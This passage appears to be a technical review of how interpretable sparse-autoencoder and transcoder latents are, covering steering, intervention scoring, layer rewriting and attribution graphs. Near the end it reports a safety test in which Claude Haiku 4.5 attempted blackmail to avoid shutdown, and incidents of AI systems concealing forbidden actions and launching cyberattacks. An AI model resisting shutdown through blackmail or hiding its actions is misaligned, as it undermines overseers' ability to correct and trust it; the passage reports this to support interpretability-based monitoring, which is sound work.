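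Kendall's rank correlation (τ) was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.159 to 0.419, so the more interpretable dictionary also steered better in about 65% of pairs. The correlation was strongest in the sparsest dictionaries, with a τ of 0.54 at an L0 of about 50, and was near zero or negative at L0 values above 500, though there were only 15 dictionaries at each level.

The study then kept only the latents whose amplification most changed the model's confidence in its next token. This more than doubled the average steering score for each of the three models, for example from 0.133 to 0.328 for Gemma 2 2B. Most latents in a dictionary are evidently poor at steering, however interpretable they are. After this selection, the rank correlation was −0.069, with a confidence interval from −0.202 to 0.067.

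This figure relates interpretability to the percentage gain from selection, not to the steering score that the selected latents reached. A dictionary with a low initial score can have a large percentage gain and still steer poorly. The figure's interval includes zero, so there is no clear evidence of a negative relation.

The comparison is also between whole dictionaries, while an effect-weighted share depends on differences between latents within one dictionary. Interpretable latents could have larger effects inside every dictionary even if the dictionaries' averages were unrelated. Steering also differs from ablation because it tests what a latent can do when an experimenter forces it to be active. A latent that steers very well may have little effect on ordinary text because it rarely fires.

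### Explaining what a latent does

Weighting an ordinary interpretability score by effect mixes evidence about what the latent does to the output with evidence about whether someone can explain when it fires. Paulo and colleagues proposed intervention scoring, which measures whether the effect itself can be explained.

An explainer model first describes how the text changes when the experimenter steers with the latent. A scorer model then reads text written with and without the intervention. If z is the explanation, the score is

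S = E[ln p(z | text with intervention)] − E[ln p(z | text without it)]

where p is the probability the scorer assigns to the explanation after reading the text. The score is high if the altered text makes the explanation much more likely. The latent for words related to reputation, whose activating texts have no simple description, is the kind this method is meant to catch.

A strong enough intervention would make any latent look interpretable, for example by forcing the model to repeat a single word. Paulo and colleagues therefore compared interventions of equal strength, measured by the average KL divergence they cause. Latents from a trained dictionary for Gemma 2 9B scored higher than those from a randomly initialised one, which supports the score's validity.

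Intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, which are based on activations. Latents whose firing was harder to explain thus had effects that were slightly easier to explain on average. An effect-weighted share could be quite different if the evaluator used intervention scores instead of fuzzing or detection scores. Intervention scores are comparable across latents because the interventions have equal strength, but this also makes the size of each latent's effect artificial, so the weights still have to come from ablations on ordinary text.

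### Whether a latent has the same effect everywhere

A single explanation of a latent's effect makes sense only if the effect is similar across texts. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* tests this in three dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B by removing a latent in up to 64 contexts, recording the change in all the logits each time, and checking whether the changes point in the same direction.

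Only three of 239 latents that were active on nearly all examples of a task had one consistent direction of effect. The tasks included copying a word from earlier in the prompt, applying an invented rule and translating, and a latent was counted once for each task in which it appeared. Another group of latents helped the model recall which country a city is in. Of the about 10,600 with enough data, 25 had one consistent direction, and between 14% and 36%, depending on the dictionary, had effects that varied within a few dimensions.

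A latent that helps the model copy an earlier word should promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. "Helps copy the earlier word" could explain it well, but no list of promoted tokens would. An intervention score based on general text might rate it as uninterpretable. Its signed effect on any one logit would also tend to cancel across prompts, but KL divergence would still detect the effect.

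Two latents can also look alike but affect the model's output on different prompts. *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, 2026), a preliminary note from Anthropic, describes two transcoder latents that both fire on the word "green" and promote tokens related to green. When the model was asked for the colour of grass in one word, inhibiting the first latent changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but inhibiting the second changed nothing. When the model was asked for the hex code of green, inhibiting the second latent changed the answer to the code for blue. An activation-based score could rate both as equally good "green" latents.

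The two differed in which latents in later layers they were connected to. To test whether this information helps in general, Goel and colleagues collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents. In each group, only one latent changed the model's behaviour on a given prompt, and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the latents from most to least likely to be that one. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random ranking would average 0.5, it scored 0.446 with the usual descriptions (the top activating texts and the promoted tokens), little better than chance. Adding the downstream connections improved the score to 0.355. The groups were few and deliberately difficult.

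The same approach helped with a safety test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Of several latents related to desperation, only one made the model attempt blackmail when amplified. Its downstream connections suggested that it concerned acting on desperation, while the others seemed to concern only discussing it. Someone monitoring the model needs to know which latent has this effect, and a label such as "desperation" doesn't show that.

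### An effect-weighted share for a whole dictionary

None of these studies reports what share of a full dictionary is interpretable when latents are weighted by effect, though such a figure may exist elsewhere. Compute is probably not the main obstacle. Backward passes over a modest corpus would give approximate effects for every latent, and an evaluator could sample a few hundred latents in proportion to their average absolute effect and score their interpretability in the usual way. The evaluator could also ablate those latents to check how accurate the gradient estimates are.

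The result would depend on the output measure, the corpus, the ablation value, the averaging method, and whether the total includes the error term. An evaluator would have to state all of these, because two groups that chose differently could report very different shares for the same dictionary and both be right. Backup between latents would be a problem even if everyone made the same choices, because a latent with a weight near zero may be unimportant or may have a substitute that takes over when it is ablated.

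## Testing the interpretable latents together

An evaluator computes each of the weighted shares described so far by scoring latents one at a time and then averaging. But a model uses its latents in combination, so these averages can't show how much of its computation is interpretable. Suppose 50 latents are active on each token and 80% of all firings come from interpretable ones. If interpretable and uninterpretable latents occur together at random, all 50 will be interpretable on only about one token in 70,000 (0.8⁵⁰). A typical token will have about ten active uninterpretable latents, and the average doesn't show whether the model could work without them.

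Weights from single ablations also suffer from backup between latents. The alternative is to treat the interpretable latents as one set and see what the model can do with and without it. Let f(S) be the model's performance when only the latents in S are in place, and let I be the set of interpretable latents. Then

sufficiency of I = [f(I) − f(∅)] / [f(all) − f(∅)]

necessity of I = [f(all) − f(all except I)] / [f(all) − f(∅)]

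where ∅ is the empty set. If the latents' effects simply added up, the two numbers would be equal. If the interpretable latents can do the task alone, and so can the uninterpretable ones, I is 100% sufficient but 0% necessary. If the model needs both groups at once, I is 0% sufficient and 100% necessary. Munigety's joint removal of 15 name latents, which left nearly all answers correct, tested only necessity.

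### Keeping or removing only the interpretable latents

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, tested both properties on GPT-2 Small. They chose the task Munigety later used, in which the model has to choose which of two names completes a sentence. Earlier research had identified the attention heads (the separate units of an attention layer) that contribute most to the model's performance on this task. Makelov and colleagues trained dictionaries on these heads, some with only sentences of this pattern and others with general web text.

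Three facts describe each prompt: which name is the answer, which name is repeated and which comes first. Makelov and colleagues built a list of possible descriptions from these facts, such as "the answer is Mary" or "the answer is Mary and her name comes first". For each latent they chose the description with the highest F1 score,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P (precision) is the share of the latent's firings on which the description is true, and R (recall) is the share of prompts fitting the description on which the latent fires. Suppose a latent fires on 100 prompts, "Mary" is the answer on 60 of them, and "Mary" is the answer on 100 prompts altogether. Then P, R and F1 are all 0.6.

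They tested sufficiency by subtracting the contributions of all latents below an F1 threshold. They tested necessity by subtracting those above it and comparing the damage with that from mean ablation. They measured performance by the difference between the logits of the two names. With a threshold of 0.6, keeping the interpretable latents often preserved much of the model's performance, and removing them often destroyed much of it.

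A second version of the experiment used pairs of prompts with different answers. Makelov and colleagues gave the high-F1 latents the values they had on the other prompt, left the rest unchanged, and checked whether the model switched to the other prompt's answer. Then they held the high-F1 latents fixed and changed all the others, to see whether the model kept its original answer. Both tests mostly succeeded at an F1 threshold of 0.6. At 0.7 and 0.8, changing the high-F1 latents switched the answer much less often, but holding only the latents above 0.8 fixed still preserved the original answer.

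These last two results seem to conflict, since a few latents that can preserve an answer against all the others should also be able to change it. The discrepancy may be because the experimenters edited only some heads, while the rest of the model still processed the original prompt and favoured the original answer. Preserving the answer would then be easier than changing it, and the success at 0.8 would overstate how much the model depends on those latents.

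The subtraction version has a different weakness, because it leaves the error term ε in place:

x − Σᵢ∉I aᵢdᵢ = b + Σᵢ∈I aᵢdᵢ + ε

The model therefore still receives everything the dictionary failed to reconstruct. If all of a dictionary's latents were dead, there would be nothing to subtract, and the empty set of interpretable latents would look perfectly sufficient. The necessity test would reveal this, since removing nothing does no damage. The second version avoids the problem by using reconstructions instead of the true activations.

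The standard for an interpretable latent was also fairly low. A description could list up to ten names, or 30 for the web-text dictionaries, and a latent that fires for ten unrelated names is predictable but not easy to understand. A latent with an F1 of 0.6 can have 40% of its firings outside its description, as in the "Mary" example.

Makelov and colleagues reported the keep-or-remove results for dictionaries trained on the task itself, so those dictionaries had only one sentence pattern to learn. Some latents in the web-text dictionaries had similar descriptions, but these dictionaries reconstructed the activations less faithfully. Changing the model's answer with them often required editing 32 or more latents per activation, compared with two to six for the task dictionaries. In this editing test, they did about as well as task dictionaries whose decoder directions had stayed at their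 random starting values. The result is encouraging for dictionaries trained on a narrow task, but it provides little evidence about general-purpose dictionaries.

The same test can be run on ordinary text, using cross-entropy loss instead of the logit difference. Suppose a model's loss is 2.5 when unmodified, 3.3 when one MLP's output is set to its average, and 2.9 when that output is replaced with the dictionary's full reconstruction. The loss is 3.1 with only the interpretable latents in the reconstruction and 3.2 with only the uninterpretable ones. Relative to the full reconstruction, the interpretable latents are (3.3 − 3.1)/(3.3 − 2.9), or 50%, sufficient and (3.2 − 2.9)/(3.3 − 2.9), or 75%, necessary. But they undo only 0.2 of the 0.8 that ablation adds to the loss, so they are 25% sufficient relative to the original MLP.

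Such a test also needs a control: a random set of latents with the same total variance. If that set also brought the loss down to 3.1, the result would depend on how many latents the experimenter kept and how strongly they fired, not on whether anyone can interpret them.

### Rewriting a layer in natural language

A person may accept an explanation that is too vague to predict when a latent fires. A stricter test is to replace the latents' true activations with ones predicted from the explanations and see whether the model still works. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tried this on the sixth layer of Pythia 160M in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*.

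Paulo and Belrose trained a transcoder to imitate the layer's MLP, using 8 billion tokens of Pythia's training text. It had 32,768 latents, of which a TopK function kept 32 active on each token. A language model wrote a one-sentence explanation for each latent. Another language model, Llama 3 Instruct 8B, then used the explanation to rate from 0 to 9 how strongly the latent should fire on the last token of a passage. Paulo and Belrose averaged the ten possible ratings, weighting each by the probability Llama gave it. They used these predictions in place of the transcoder's encoder and left the decoder unchanged.

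Llama's raw predictions were far too high. Paulo and Belrose corrected them with quantile normalisation, which keeps the order of a latent's predictions but changes their values to match the distribution of its true activations. The average latent fires on 32 of every 32,768 tokens, or about 0.1%, so in a sample of 10,000 passages, normalisation leaves only about its ten highest predictions above zero. They then again kept only the 32 largest predictions on each token.

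They measured the harm by comparing the model's loss with that of earlier checkpoints, which are copies of Pythia saved during training. The transcoder alone, with its true activations, raised the loss to that of a checkpoint trained on 25% of the data. With every activation predicted from an explanation, the model was only as good as a checkpoint trained on 10–15% of the data. Setting the MLP's output to zero did about as much damage. The explanations thus preserved almost none of the benefit that the transcoder's latents provide. (The checkpoint comparison is rough, because the loss on these passages did not fall steadily during training.)

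Paulo and Belrose also replaced the activations of only some latents with predictions and kept the true activations for the rest. Replacing the latents that had the best detection scores did less harm than replacing the same number at random, which was worse than setting the corresponding part of the transcoder to zero. The detection score therefore identifies better explanations. But even for the best-scoring latents, using the predictions was only slightly better than setting them to zero, whatever fraction of the latents they replaced.

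An SAE on the residual stream at the same layer gave similar results but was a worse starting point, since the SAE alone reduced the model's performance to roughly that of a checkpoint trained on 10% of the data. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs then available into the residual stream usually leaves a language model performing like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, pointed out that a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, which a percentage of loss recovered does not show. In a reply, Leo Gao agreed and proposed also measuring a dictionary's quality by whether people can write explanations that are both necessary and sufficient for a latent to fire.

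### Why 99% is not enough

Sensitivity is the share of active latents that the predictor marks as active, and specificity is the share of inactive latents that it marks as inactive. Paulo and Belrose blame low specificity for most of the failure. With 32 of 32,768 latents active, 32,736 are inactive on each token. If specificity is 99%, then

false activations = 0.01 × 32,736 ≈ 327

Paulo and Belrose round the number of false activations to 320, ten times the number of latents that are actually active. Even if the predictor also found all 32 true activations, only 9% of its 359 predicted activations would be correct. Yet on a detection test with equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages, the same explanations would average 99.5% accuracy.

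The measured specificity was only about 80%, which would produce about 6,500 false activations on each token. The predictor would need a specificity of 99.9% to have as few false activations as true ones. Without normalisation, replacing even 20% of the latents ruined the model's performance. Replacing all of them left the model little better than one that had barely begun training.

Normalisation removes most of the false activations but also many correct ones, so the predictor goes from marking far too many latents as active to missing many active ones. The results were much worse when the correction used 1,000 passages instead of 10,000. An average latent has only about one true firing in the smaller sample.

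When Paulo and Belrose instead matched the predictions to the true activations on the test passages, the rewritten model did better than with the MLP set to zero. They expected 100,000 passages to bring a similar improvement without using the test data. They lacked the compute to check, because 10,000 passages already required about 327 million predictions. The finding that the explanations are no better than zeroing the MLP may therefore be partly due to too little calibration data. But the low specificity comes from the explanations and the predictor, so more calibration data would not fix it.

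A companion experiment from EleutherAI, the nonprofit where Paulo and Belrose worked, shows the same problem in a larger model. The dictionary had 131,000 latents for layer 11 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 50 active per token. For each passage, Llama 3.1 8B had to pick out the active latents from a list that also contained 1,000 inactive ones. It correctly identified about 90% of the inactive latents. At that rate, it would wrongly mark about 13,000 latents as active across the whole dictionary.

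Raising the confidence required to call a latent active did not help. At a threshold of 50%, the predictor would mark about 9,000 latents as active, including about 20 of the truly active ones (40%). At 99.9%, it would still mark about 170, and these would rarely include even one that was truly active.

Predicting how strongly a latent fires was also difficult. Even when the predictor was given only active latents, its ratings correlated with the true activation strengths at between 0.16 and 0.21.

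The Gemma experiment was more encouraging about the strongest firings, which the predictor identified more accurately than weak ones. When the researchers kept only the top 20% of active latents on each token, with their true activations, the KL divergence from the original model was of the same order as with the whole dictionary. Missing weak firings may therefore do little harm, but missing a few of the strongest could push the KL divergence above 10 nats, a very large change in the model's predictions.

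### Whether the explanations or the latents are to blame

These results may show a weakness in one-sentence explanations rather than in the latents. For example, a paragraph might precisely describe a latent that "words about buildings" explains poorly. Paulo and Belrose call for more detailed explanations and suggest writing them from pairs of similar latents, so that the explainer has to identify how they differ.

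The Gemma experiment gives this reply some support. Replacing the 8-billion-parameter predictor with a 70-billion-parameter one raised sensitivity only from 42% to 44%, so the predictor's size was probably not the main limit. EleutherAI got a larger gain, from 34% to 42%, by giving the explainer examples from the whole range of activations instead of only the strongest. Giving the predictor each explanation's detection or fuzzing score raised sensitivity to 57–58%, probably because it could then give more weight to the more reliable explanations.

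More recent work on neurons also suggests that better descriptions would help. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents run experiments on individual neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and write descriptions of them. Using these descriptions, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also predict strong activations well enough to undo 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron. Most of the neurons' effect on the model's loss seems to come from strong activations, since removing the weakest 92.2% of activations raised the loss by only 2.9%.

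If careful descriptions work this well for neurons, which researchers had long considered harder to interpret than latents, then latents can probably also be described better than the explanations of 2025 suggest. But the 73% applies to ablating a neuron, not rewriting a whole layer, so it does not show how errors would accumulate across many units. If each of a thousand descriptions wrongly predicts activity in 5% of random passages, together they would average 50 false activations per passage.

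Some latents may also have no precise description of a reasonable length. Short explanations could give poor results for this reason or because they are badly written. Repeating the experiment with increasingly long explanations, for the same latents and predictor, would help distinguish the two. If the loss kept falling, the short explanations were at fault. If it levelled off near the zero baseline, the latents would be the more likely problem, although a weak predictor could have the same effect.

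A model could run perfectly on activations predicted from the explanations even if nobody understood what the latents do to its output. The explanations predict only when the latents fire. The decoder then turns the predicted activations into an output using thousands of learned numbers that nobody has put into words. Paulo and Belrose's transcoder also had a skip connection, a matrix that maps the MLP's input directly to part of its output without using any latents.

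A similar problem affects the natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. Šekrst and Geld give the example of an explanation that the model is deciding to soften bad news. Replacing this with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the reconstruction score only to the extent that the new wording changed the reconstructed vector.

Šekrst and Geld discuss a case where changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in an explanation altered the reconstruction enough to change the model's behaviour. However, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) argues that the reconstruction can be more or less sensitive to a reversed claim than the model is.

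### How much influence passes through the latents

Both kinds of test so far involve only part of a model, but in much of the computation, layers build on earlier ones. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer language model with one cross-layer transcoder, the type of dictionary whose dense latents Chen and Batson examined. They kept the attention layers, and their largest dictionary had 10 million latents.

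This replacement model and the original had the same most likely next token on 50% of the test prompts. The original model got all of these prompts right with less than 80% confidence, so the test excludes the easiest tokens, and agreement would probably be higher on ordinary text. Even so, the replacement model is often wrong, partly because errors from earlier layers carry into the activations that later latents receive.

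To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add the error term back at every layer. They also freeze the normalisation factors and the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others. The resulting model has exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. This match is guaranteed by construction, so it doesn't show that the latents explain the output, since the error terms may supply much of it.

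They then draw an attribution graph, whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the error terms and the possible outputs. Each edge gives the direct contribution of one node to another. For a latent s that contributes to a latent t, it is

A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t)

where aₛ is the activation of s and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection. For example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, latents for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" contribute to latents that promote the letters D, A and G in the right positions, and these contribute to the output.

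Two scores summarise how much of a graph depends on error terms. Both use the absolute sizes of the edges, scaled so that the edges into each node sum to 1. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens and passes through latents, rather than starting at error terms. The completeness score is the share of each node's direct input that comes from latents or tokens rather than error terms, averaged across nodes, giving more weight to nodes that influence the output more.

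Suppose the output gets 60% of its input from latent A, 20% from latent B and 20% from an error term. A gets half of its input from tokens and half from another error term, while B gets all of its input from tokens. The influence that reaches the output from tokens is

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.5

so the replacement score is 50%. For completeness, the output has a weight of 1, A has 0.6 and B has 0.2. Their inputs are 80%, 50% and 100% free of error terms, which gives

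(1 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1) / (1 + 0.6 + 0.2) = 1.3 / 1.8 = 72%

The completeness score is higher because A gets partial credit for each link, even though the influence passing through it comes partly from an error term.

Both scores count all latents, whether or not anyone can interpret them. If nobody understood latent A, the graph would still have a replacement score of 50% and a completeness score of 72%. An evaluator could adapt the replacement score by counting only paths on which every latent is interpretable. Only the path through B would then count, and it carries 20% of the influence.

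Longer paths through latents are less likely to be fully interpretable. If each latent on a path has a 90% chance of being interpretable, independently of the others, a path through five latents has only a 59% chance of being fully interpretable. Weighting latents individually doesn't capture this effect, because it depends on how the latents are connected.

A graph with a high replacement score would also leave out part of the computation. Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph shows what information moves between tokens but not why it moves. In the graph for the acronym example, "National" has very little influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by changing the attention patterns, which their method doesn't explain.

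The graph may also describe a different mechanism from the one the original model uses. To check, Ameisen and colleagues changed the activations of latents in the original model and compared the effects with those the graph predicts. The two generally agreed in direction and pattern, with some deviations. This is better evidence than matching outputs alone, because the error terms guarantee that the outputs match.

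In practice, people read an even smaller part of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues usually prune each graph to about a tenth of its nodes, which lowers the explained share of the behaviour by 20%. A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Even if every latent were individually interpretable, a reader would still have to understand how they work together.

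### How two research teams changed their priorities

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give SAE research a lower priority. Its main evidence came from practical experiments on harmful requests, in which Smith and colleagues found that a simple linear probe did much better than an SAE's latents. The decision did not depend on showing that most of the model's computation was uninterpretable, and a dictionary could do badly on this task even if most of its latents were readable.

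By December 2025, the team had moved further from seeking a complete account. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a change from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to working directly on problems that matter for developing AI safely. The team now wanted to choose problems where it had a comparative advantage and to measure progress by experiment. Under this approach, a method that solves the problem is useful even if it leaves most of the model unexplained.

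Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change in 2026. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team had mainly tried to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now concentrates on work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce, while translating internal activity into text is proving easier.

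Lindsey also gives reasons unrelated to the quality of dictionaries. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, which makes it harder to catch misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. The team also has to investigate incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real targets and attempts to conceal forbidden actions. A tool that reveals what a model was considering when it acted can be useful in these investigations long before anyone can explain everything the model computed.
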